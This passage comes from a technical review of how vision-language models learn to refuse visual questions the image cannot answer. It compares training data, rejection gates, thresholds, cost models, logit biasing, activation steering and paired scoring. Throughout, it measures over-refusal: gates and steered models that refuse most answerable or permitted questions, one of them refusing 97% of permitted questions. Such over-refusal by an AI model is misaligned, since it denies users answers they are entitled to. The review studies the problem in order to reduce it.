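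Generic refusals therefore cannot substitute for wrong images, but changing the question still might. The 9,000 examples use only 36 question templates, each appearing about 250 times and always with a refusal, so a model can memorise the questions without using the images. The fair baseline is the model trained only on real images, since both learned the same short answers. The generic questions lowered the mirage rate from that model's 96.4% to 77.3%, so a little of the refusal carried over.

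LRV-Instruction makes the same comparison more demanding. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it is an instruction-tuning dataset whose negative examples ask about absent objects, much like asking about a toaster in a kitchen without one, and whose answers reject the false premise. Fine-tuning on it for the same number of steps still left a mirage rate of 73.9%.

### When rewritten questions are enough

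*Semantic Flip* seems to conflict with the findings of Ahmed and colleagues, for whom rewriting questions was the weak option. In its campus test, a gate trained only on rewritten questions caught about 94% of the unanswerable questions at its best setting, while a gate trained only on edited videos caught 64%.

Much of the difference comes from the tests. Every unanswerable item in *Semantic Flip* pairs an intact video of the right place with a question written to be unanswerable from that video. In the main TIDE test, every question was answerable from its original image, and only the image changed. In both cases, the training examples that resembled the test worked best.

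*Semantic Flip* also measures transfer within rewritten questions. The fine variant of its rewriter covers three of the five types in the house-video test. The last column compares each refusal rate with the 47.9% of answerable questions that the same gate refused:

| Type of question | Covered by the rewriter | Test questions | Refused | Points above the false-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
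| Subjective judgement | Yes | 37 | 91.9% | 44 |
| Information the video lacks | No | 37 | 89.2% | 41 |
| False premise | Yes | 42 | 88.1% | 40 |
| Ambiguous reference | Yes | 36 | 69.4% | 22 |
| Needs a physical act | No | 38 | 68.4% | 21 |

A gate that refused questions at random, at the false-refusal rate of 47.9%, would catch 47.9% of every type, so a refusal rate of 68.4% is only 20.5 points better than random. Still, both types the rewriter didn't target are above 47.9%, and questions about information the video lacks are refused as often as the types it did target. With fewer than 45 questions per type, each rate could easily be off by 10 points or more.

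*Semantic Flip* takes this as a sign that the gate has learned a general signal, but the two uncovered types are a poor test of that claim because their wording often shows that they are unanswerable. A harder test would be to leave false-premise questions out of the training examples and see whether the gate still refuses them, since it can often detect them only by checking the video.

The gate trained only on edited videos gives a rough measure of transfer from changed images to changed questions. It caught 64% of the unanswerable questions in the campus test, or about 86 of 135. Of the 135, 68 were about absent objects, like those erased from the edited videos, and 67 were about properties such as temperature. Even if the gate caught all 68 questions about absent objects, it must have refused at least 18 of the other 67, or 27%. But it also refused 19% of the answerable questions, so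 the result is compatible with almost no transfer from erased objects to questions about temperature.

The fine-tuning experiments of Suresh and colleagues cannot show how far the training transfers, because they trained and tested on the same benchmark, which covers questions that need outside context, false premises, subjective or philosophical questions, and vague descriptions. But another of their experiments suggests that these types share part of a mechanism. They averaged a model's internal representations separately for questions it had refused and questions it had answered, then added the difference between the two averages to its representations while it responded to new questions. This made all three models refuse more often under every prompt they tried, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. Without added instructions, the effect was smallest for subjective and philosophical questions,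 at 1.6 to 2.6 points. The shared part may be a general readiness to refuse rather than recognition that evidence is missing.

### Two explanations and an experiment

One interpretation is that a model learns to refuse only the kinds of failure in its training data. Training on blank images would teach it to refuse blank images, and training on rewritten questions would teach it to refuse oddly chosen questions. Much of the ablation table fits this interpretation, but in one row, a model trained on wrong images from the same domain and none from other domains produced mirages for only 5.0% of other-domain images. The preliminary study also left other-domain images out of training, and the mirage rate for them fell from 76.4% to 5.4% under the judge that read only the responses.

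The alternative explanation is that a model learns the simplest cue that separates the training examples. With real and blank images, darkness is enough. With images from other domains, the type of scene is nearly enough. With same-domain images, the model has to compare the question with the picture more closely, which also helps it detect images from other domains. With 36 generic templates, the wording alone is enough. This explains more of the table, but not all of it. A model that actually checked for a kettle would also refuse a black rectangle, yet the model trained on same-domain images still produced mirages for 62.4% of the blank images, compared with 72.4% for the original model.

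The two explanations differ on whether it matters if the image or the question is changed. Suppose a training example pairs "What colour is the kettle?" with a photograph of a bathroom. Changing the image that went with the kettle question or the question that went with the bathroom photograph would produce the same pair, so Ahmed and colleagues left such swapped questions out of their generic control. Their wrong-image examples may therefore differ from the templates because every question appears with both an answer and a refusal, which makes its wording useless as a cue.

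An experiment could separate the explanations by fine-tuning one VLM on four training sets of the same size, each with the same share of refusals:

- **Generic questions:** real images with questions that no picture can answer.
- **Balanced near-miss questions:** rewritten questions, each joined to one image that does not answer it and another that does.
- **Erased objects:** edited images that no longer show the object, along with images that have lost something irrelevant.
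- **Wrong images:** same-domain and other-domain images, as in TIDE.

The comparison would then test every model on every kind of unanswerable pair, including blank images, and on closely matched answerable questions. It should hold the false-refusal rate fixed and use several seeds, since TIDE's false refusals vary so much between runs. If training on the balanced near-miss questions reduced mirages for wrong images about as much as training on wrong images does, the result would favor the easiest-cue explanation, and developers could choose whichever examples are easiest to make. If it reduced those mirages no more than training on the generic questions does, developers would have to include examples of every kind of failure that matters.

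A quicker first step, requiring no new training, would be to test the TIDE models on *Semantic Flip*'s unanswerable questions and *Semantic Flip*'s gate on blank and swapped videos. Neither paper's main results include either test.

Until someone does this, it is safer to train on each kind of failure the system is likely to meet. For a robot with its own camera, that means mostly rewritten questions and erased objects. For a program that reads X-rays from a hospital archive, wrong images matter more. Blank images belong in both sets because they take almost no effort to make. When Ahmed and colleagues added them to the two kinds of wrong image, mirages for blank images fell from 21.8% to zero, and false refusals did not rise.

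## Choosing the threshold and testing for over-refusal

Every method described so far leaves the developer to decide how readily the system should refuse. A system that refuses fewer answerable questions usually also answers more unanswerable ones, so the best setting depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions and how much each kind of error harms them.

### How F1 hides over-refusal

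F1 is a poor guide to this decision. If a share π of the test questions is unanswerable, a system that refuses everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

A model that refuses every question scores an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced test, which the best prompt for a 32B model in *Semantic Flip* barely beat. If nine in ten test questions were unanswerable, it would score 0.947. An F1 for refusal therefore means little without the always-refuse score for the same test.

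F1 can also stay the same while a system's behaviour changes completely. *Semantic Flip* gives results for a rerun of its gate at five thresholds, on 190 answerable and 190 unanswerable questions:

| Threshold | F1 | Recall | Specificity | Unanswerable questions missed | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.703 | 0.990 | 0.174 | 2 | 157 |
| 0.4 | 0.727 | 0.947 | 0.342 | 10 | 125 |
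| 0.5 | 0.738 | 0.905 | 0.453 | 18 | 104 |
| 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.842 | 0.668 | 30 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 0.699 | 0.653 | 0.784 | 66 | 41 |

F1 is 0.70 at both ends of the table, but the gate refuses 157 answerable questions at a threshold of 0.3 and only 41 at 0.7. *Semantic Flip* describes F1 as largely insensitive to the threshold. Between 0.4 and 0.6 it does change by only about 5 points, but over that range the number of false refusals halves. (The paper also calls 0.3 the conservative end of the range and 0.7 the aggressive end. Since the gate refuses when its score is above the threshold, it refuses most at 0.3.)

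A threshold of 0.6 looks best here, but this table uses the test questions, so choosing 0.6 from it and then reporting the F1 of 0.775 would probably overstate how well the gate does on new questions. *Semantic Flip* keeps 0.5 as its default, so its headline results don't have this problem. A developer should choose the threshold on separate validation questions, as Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues did in *Dr. No* (2026), a study of how to adjust refusals inside a frozen VLM.

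### A rule for when to refuse

Suppose a question is unanswerable with probability q. Let c_miss be the cost of answering an unanswerable question and c_false the cost of refusing an answerable one. Answering costs q × c_miss on average, and refusing costs (1 − q) × c_false. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

q > c_false ÷ (c_false + c_miss)

If one miss is as bad as four false refusals, the system should refuse whenever q is above 0.2. The ratio depends on the use, and a miss is worse when a robot acts on the answer.

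The gate's score is not q, even if the gate is perfectly trained. The class weights in its loss give the two labels equal influence, so the score p estimates the probability of unanswerability in a world where half of all questions are unanswerable. If the true share is π, Bayes' rule corrects the odds:

q ÷ (1 − q) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [π ÷ (1 − π)]

Putting this into the rule gives the threshold for the gate's own score:

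refuse if p > c_false × (1 − π) ÷ [c_false × (1 − π) + c_miss × π]

If a miss is as bad as four false refusals, the threshold is 0.20 when half the questions are unanswerable and 0.69 when one in ten is. The gate should require more evidence before it refuses when unanswerable questions are rarer.

### What the gate costs over 1,000 questions

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, 10% of them unanswerable, and each false refusal counts as 1 point of harm and each miss as 4. At its default threshold of 0.5, the gate misses 9.5 of the 100 unanswerable questions (38 points) and refuses 493 of the 900 answerable ones (493 points), for a total of 531. Without a gate, the VLM would answer all 100 unanswerable questions, for a total of 400. The gate therefore does more harm than good at this threshold, and only about one in six of its refusals is correct.

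Here are the totals for other thresholds and for two other shares of unanswerable questions. The middle share is the one that Wu and colleagues found when they asked people to write questions for a robot:

| Setting | 10% unanswerable | 32.4% unanswerable | 50% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 400 | 1,296 | 2,000 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 748 | 572 | 434 |
| Threshold 0.4 | 613 | 513 | 434 |
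| Threshold 0.5 | 531 | 493 | 463 |
| Threshold 0.6 | 362 | 429 | 482 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 333 | 596 | 803 |
| Refuse everything | 900 | 676 | 500 |

When half the questions are unanswerable, the gate at 0.5 incurs a penalty of 463, compared with 2,000 for no gate and 500 for refusing every question. A balanced test that penalizes misses heavily makes almost any willingness to refuse look good, so we can infer little from the results about a product whose users mostly ask answerable questions.

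If 10% of questions are unanswerable, the gate at a threshold of 0.5 is worth having only if answering an unanswerable question is more than 5.4 times as bad as refusing an answerable one. At a threshold of 0.7, the break-even ratio is 3.0. If only 1% of questions were unanswerable, the ratio would be about 33 even at 0.7.

The totals are accurate only if recall and specificity stay the same when the share of unanswerable questions changes. They may not, because the gate catches some types of question much more often than others, and the mix of types in real use will differ from the mix in the test. The "no gate" case is also calculated as if the VLM never refuses on its own, which makes the gate look slightly more useful than it is.

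A better gate changes these totals more than a better threshold does. The total for 1,000 questions, 10% of them unanswerable, would be about 52 with the error rates of the best gate in the campus test of *Semantic Flip*.

### Whether the scores are probabilities

The rule also assumes that the gate's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the balanced test questions scored around 0.6 are unanswerable. The cost table suggests that this assumption fails. When 32.4% of questions are unanswerable, the rule gives a threshold of 0.34, but the threshold with the lowest cost in the table is 0.6.

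The threshold results contain enough information to check. For example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 lets through 12 more unanswerable questions and 41 more answerable ones, so those 53 questions had scores between 0.5 and 0.6. Repeating the subtraction gives the following groups:

| Gate's score | Unanswerable | Answerable | Share unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 2 | 33 | 6% |
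| 0.3 to 0.4 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 8 | 21 | 28% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 12 | 41 | 23% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36 | 22 | 62% |
| Above 0.7 | 124 | 41 | 75% |

Between 0.3 and 0.6, the scores are much too high. A score of 0.55 should mean that a question is slightly more likely than not to be unanswerable, but fewer than a quarter of these questions were. One likely reason is that the gate learned its probabilities from synthetic examples, whereas the test questions came from people.

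Applying the rule to the measured shares in the last column fixes this. When 32.4% of questions are unanswerable, refusing is better than answering for groups with a share above 34%, which are those with scores above 0.6. When 10% are unanswerable, the share must exceed 69%, which limits refusal to scores above 0.7. Both thresholds match the lowest-cost ones in the cost table. At 50%, the cut-off is 20%, exactly the share for scores between 0.3 and 0.4, so thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 have the same cost.

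A developer should measure these shares on validation questions. The groups here are small, so the jump from 23% to 62% may be partly luck.

### Making a fine-tuned model refuse less

A fine-tuned VLM writes its refusals as text, so there is no separate score to compare with a threshold. But a developer can make the first token of a refusal more or less likely by changing its logit, the raw score the model gives each token before picking one. Adding a number b to a token's logit multiplies that token's odds by e^b. Suppose that, when asked about the kettle, the model is 60% likely to start a refusal and 40% likely to start with "red". Adding b = −1 to the refusal token's logit lowers the chance of a refusal to 36%, so a model that always picks the most likely token now answers "red".

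Ahmed and colleagues tried this on one of their TIDE models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with one random seed. On the development questions, the bias cut false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, and the mirage rate was then 10.3%. The paper reports a mirage rate of 6.0% for a TIDE model with the same initial false-refusal rate. If that was the starting point here too, the bias prevents about 19 false refusals per 100 answerable questions but adds about 4 mirages per 100 bad images. In the 1,000-question example with 10% unanswerable, that would cut the cost from 287 to 131.

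The bias also makes training runs easier to compare. Two seeds of the same model differed in mirage rate by 8.1 points as trained, but by at most 2.7 points once the bias was set to give them the same false-refusal rate. Most of the difference therefore came from how readily they refused.

This trick works only if the first token shows whether the model will refuse. With TIDE it nearly always does, because the model learns to begin refusals with "I can't answer this question", while most answers are a few words such as "red". If a model refused with "The picture shows no toaster" and answered with "The toaster is silver", both would start with "The", and biasing that token would not favor either one.

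### Steering refusals through hidden states

Activation steering makes the adjustment earlier, by adding a vector to the model's hidden states while it processes the question. Hasanov and colleagues build the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set, in this case 32,768. Their method has four steps:

1. They give LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, a small open VLM, 5,000 answerable questions and 20,000 synthetic unanswerable ones, each with "Unanswerable" among the options. The unanswerable ones include questions joined to the wrong picture, questions about absent objects and false premises.
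2. They keep the questions that the model handles correctly and find which features are most active when it refuses and which when it answers.
3. They add up the directions of the top three refusal features to get v_A, and those of the top three answering features to get v_C.
4. For a new question, they change the hidden state h at one layer to h + g × α × (v_A − v_C).

The strength α is the same for every question. The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the activity of the refusal features, so the push toward refusal is strong only when those features are already active. This is meant to keep the model from refusing answerable questions. The procedure adds about 1% to the running time.

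Hasanov and colleagues tested it on a multiple-choice version of *UNK-VQA*, along with the simpler method of adding a bias to the logit of the "Unanswerable" option:

| Method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions refused | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Instruction to refuse when necessary | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Bias of 1 | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3% |
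| Bias of 2 | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0% |
| Bias of 5 | 9.2% | 88.4% | 16.6% |
| Steering, α = 1 | 35.7% | 38.1% | 36.9% |
| Steering, α = 5 | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |
| Steering, α = 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% | 38.2% |

At α = 5, the strength chosen on validation data, steering gained 17 points on unanswerable questions and lost 6 on answerable ones. The choice of features matters, since steering with random features gave a harmonic mean of only 35.6%.

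Steering's advantage over a bias is less clear. In the paper's main comparison, steering beats a bias of 1, also chosen on validation data, by 2.4 points in harmonic mean. But a bias of 2 gives nearly the same results as steering with α = 7. At milder settings, steering refuses clearly more unanswerable questions for the same loss of correct answers, but at stronger settings it has almost no advantage.

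The harmonic mean improves on F1 because it gives 0 to a system that refuses everything. An ordinary average of the two percentages would give that system 50% on this test and steering at α = 5 40.9%, mainly because LLaVA answers so few of the answerable questions correctly. These percentages also don't show how much steering over-refuses, because the first column doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers.

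Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure false refusals in *Steering to Say No*, but for a different purpose. Their method lets a VLM answer questions on permitted subjects, such as biology, and makes it refuse all others, so the refusals don't depend on whether visual evidence is missing. They append a refusal such as "Sorry," to forbidden questions and measure how the model's hidden states change on average. They then train a small network to produce a similar change when the VLM is in use.

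When the network was trained only to do that, the VLM refused 95.0% of the forbidden questions in one test, but also 97.0% of the permitted ones. Yang and colleagues then added loss terms that penalise any change to the hidden states of permitted questions and keep the changes for permitted and forbidden questions from pointing in the same direction. This cut false refusals to 0.5%, while the VLM still refused 95.0% of forbidden questions. Across four VLMs, human judges found false refusals on at most 0.5% of permitted science questions from one dataset and at most 10.5% of the harder, college-level questions from MMMU.

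The 97.0% is a warning that pushing a model toward refusal can make it refuse every question unless something restrains it. The low rates after the fix are less relevant to questions about kettles and toasters, because the network can usually tell from the wording alone whether a question is about biology and therefore forbidden, without checking the picture.

### Scoring questions in pairs

A test for over-refusal needs answerable questions that closely resemble the unanswerable ones. The most direct way to use them is to score each pair together, so that a model gets credit only if it answers "red" to the kettle question and refuses the toaster question for the same picture. A model that refuses everything or answers everything then scores 0.

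MM-UPD, the multiple-choice test that Vardi and colleagues used for *CLIP-UP*, calls this dual accuracy. Hasanov and colleagues describe its three parts, which for the kettle question might look like this:

| Part of MM-UPD | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | The correct option is missing | The options are blue, green and yellow |
| Incompatible answers | No option fits the question | The options are Monday, Tuesday and Friday |
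| Incompatible question | The picture does not fit the question | The picture shows a bathroom with no kettle |

Only the incompatible-question part tests for missing visual evidence. In the other two, the picture still shows a red kettle and the problem is in the answer options, so a developer who wants to test for missing evidence should report the incompatible-question score separately. Results also differed between the parts. Steering raised LLaVA's dual accuracy from 53.4% to 57.6% on incompatible questions, but on absent answers it reached only 30.2%, compared with 41.3% from rejecting LLaVA's least confident answers.

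Dual accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gets both questions right, can't be calculated from the separate scores alone. If a model correctly answers a fraction a of the answerable questions and refuses a fraction u of the unanswerable ones, its dual accuracy can be anywhere from a + u − 1 to the smaller of a and u. Scores of 70% and 80%, for example, allow a dual accuracy from 50% to 70%. In the tests of *CLIP-UP* on open questions, the LoRA version of InternVL3-8B got both right in 42.9% of pairs. Its separate scores were 66.1% and 67.0%, which would give 44.3% if success on one question were independent of success on the other. So the model was no better at telling the two questions in a pair apart than its separate scores would suggest.

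The same arithmetic can reveal inconsistent scoring. When instructed to refuse if necessary, LLaVA correctly answered 63.0% of the answerable questions in the incompatible-question part and refused 97.1% of the unanswerable ones. Under the same scoring rule, it should have gotten both questions right in at least 60.1% of pairs, but Hasanov and colleagues report 52.3%. They presumably applied a stricter rule to pairs, perhaps requiring the right response for every ordering of the options. A paper that reports dual accuracy should state whether the separate scores follow the same rule.

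### Questions that are only partly answerable

People often ask two things at once. If someone asks "What colour are the kettle and the toaster?" about the kitchen photograph, a good answer is that the kettle is red and there is no toaster. If the model refuses the whole question, the user doesn't learn the kettle's colour, but if it gives a colour for both objects, it makes up a toaster that isn't in the photograph.

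*Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) introduces KoNA, a benchmark for this situation. Each of its 3,100 items has three versions of a question:

- a single question that the model should not simply answer, such as the toaster question;
- a compound question that adds an answerable part, such as the kettle and toaster together;
- a fully answerable question for contrast.

The contrast question tests whether a model that handles the toaster correctly has merely become reluctant to answer anything. VLMs did worse on the compound questions than on the single ones. Small open models fine-tuned on KoNA, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning, handled the unanswerable parts much better and kept most of their performance on fully answerable questions.

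KoNA covers false premises, things the picture doesn't show, things nobody can know, tasks the model can't perform, and unsafe requests. The unsafe requests, like the earlier question about a bank card, need a separate score.

Compound questions are a particular problem for a rejection gate because it can only block or pass the whole question. A developer could have a language model split the question first and run the gate on each part. The test should then count the parts separately. For example, if a question asks for the colours of the kettle and the toaster but the image shows only the kettle, withholding the kettle's colour is a false refusal and giving a colour for the toaster is a miss.

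### Separating refusals from wrong answers

A test needs to count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately on answerable questions, because wrong answers and refusals need different fixes. Adding a bias or changing the threshold might recover answers lost to refusals, but neither will help a model that misreads the picture.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) scores responses this way on a harder test, MM-AQA. It has 2,079 questions based on MMMU and a long-document benchmark, and roughly half are unanswerable. To make an unanswerable question, a program identifies the evidence the original question depends on and removes or corrupts it, for example by cropping a diagram, hiding a page, altering the numbers in a table or adding a caption that contradicts the picture. Two VLMs check each result, and people review the cases where the VLMs disagree.

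The paper reports accuracy on answerable questions and an overall refusal rate. Its percentages for the MMMU part fit about 300 answerable and 252 unanswerable questions, which makes it possible to estimate the refusals and wrong answers on answerable questions:

| System | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Answerable: wrong | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 60.7% | about 0% | about 39% | 1.2% |
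| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strong instruction to refuse if unsure | 59.7% | about 5% | about 36% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a verifier | 39.0% | about 52% | about 9% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5 with a verifier | 59.1% | about 18% | about 23% | 64.4% |

The verifier is a second copy of the model that checks the first copy's answer and can replace it with "I don't know". The two systems with a verifier were also given the strong instruction and reasoned step by step.

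With the verifier, Claude's accuracy fell by about 21 points and its refusals rose from about 5% to 52%, but its wrong answers fell from about 36% to 9%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. A hospital might accept that many refusals, but most people asking an everyday question, such as one about a kettle, would not. The strong instruction without a verifier is easier to recommend, because it raised correct refusals by 40 points and lowered accuracy by only 1 point.

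No system in the study exceeded 65% on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Newer systems may do better than these 2025 models, but the pattern of errors may persist. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that the models tended to refuse when evidence was absent but tried to interpret evidence that was degraded or contradictory. A test that only asks about missing objects would not reveal that weakness, so it should also include blurred, cropped and contradictory pictures. It also needs answerable versions of each, such as a question about a clearly visible kettle in a photograph with a blurred corner, to identify models that refuse every imperfect picture.

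### Enough questions and enough runs

Measuring false-refusal rates precisely takes larger tests than researchers usually run. With 190 answerable questions, the specificity of 0.668 at a threshold of 0.6 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Measuring a false-refusal rate of 10% to within 2 points takes nearly 900 answerable questions. These are easy to collect, because any existing visual question dataset has thousands, but the test also needs enough answerable questions that are nearly identical to unanswerable ones.

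A single training run isn't enough either, because TIDE's false-refusal rate varied so much between seeds. *Semantic Flip* leaves the VLM's weights unchanged, and its false refusals also varied between runs. Such methods may still vary less, since Hasanov and colleagues got nearly identical results when they repeated their feature search with three seeds.

Averaging recall and specificity over seeds can hide these differences, since one run may refuse too much and another too little. It is more informative to adjust each run's threshold on validation questions until all runs have the same false-refusal rate, say 5%, and then compare how many unanswerable test questions each one refuses. Evaluators should still report the false-refusal rate on the answerable test questions, because a threshold that gives 5% on the validation set may give 10% on new pictures.
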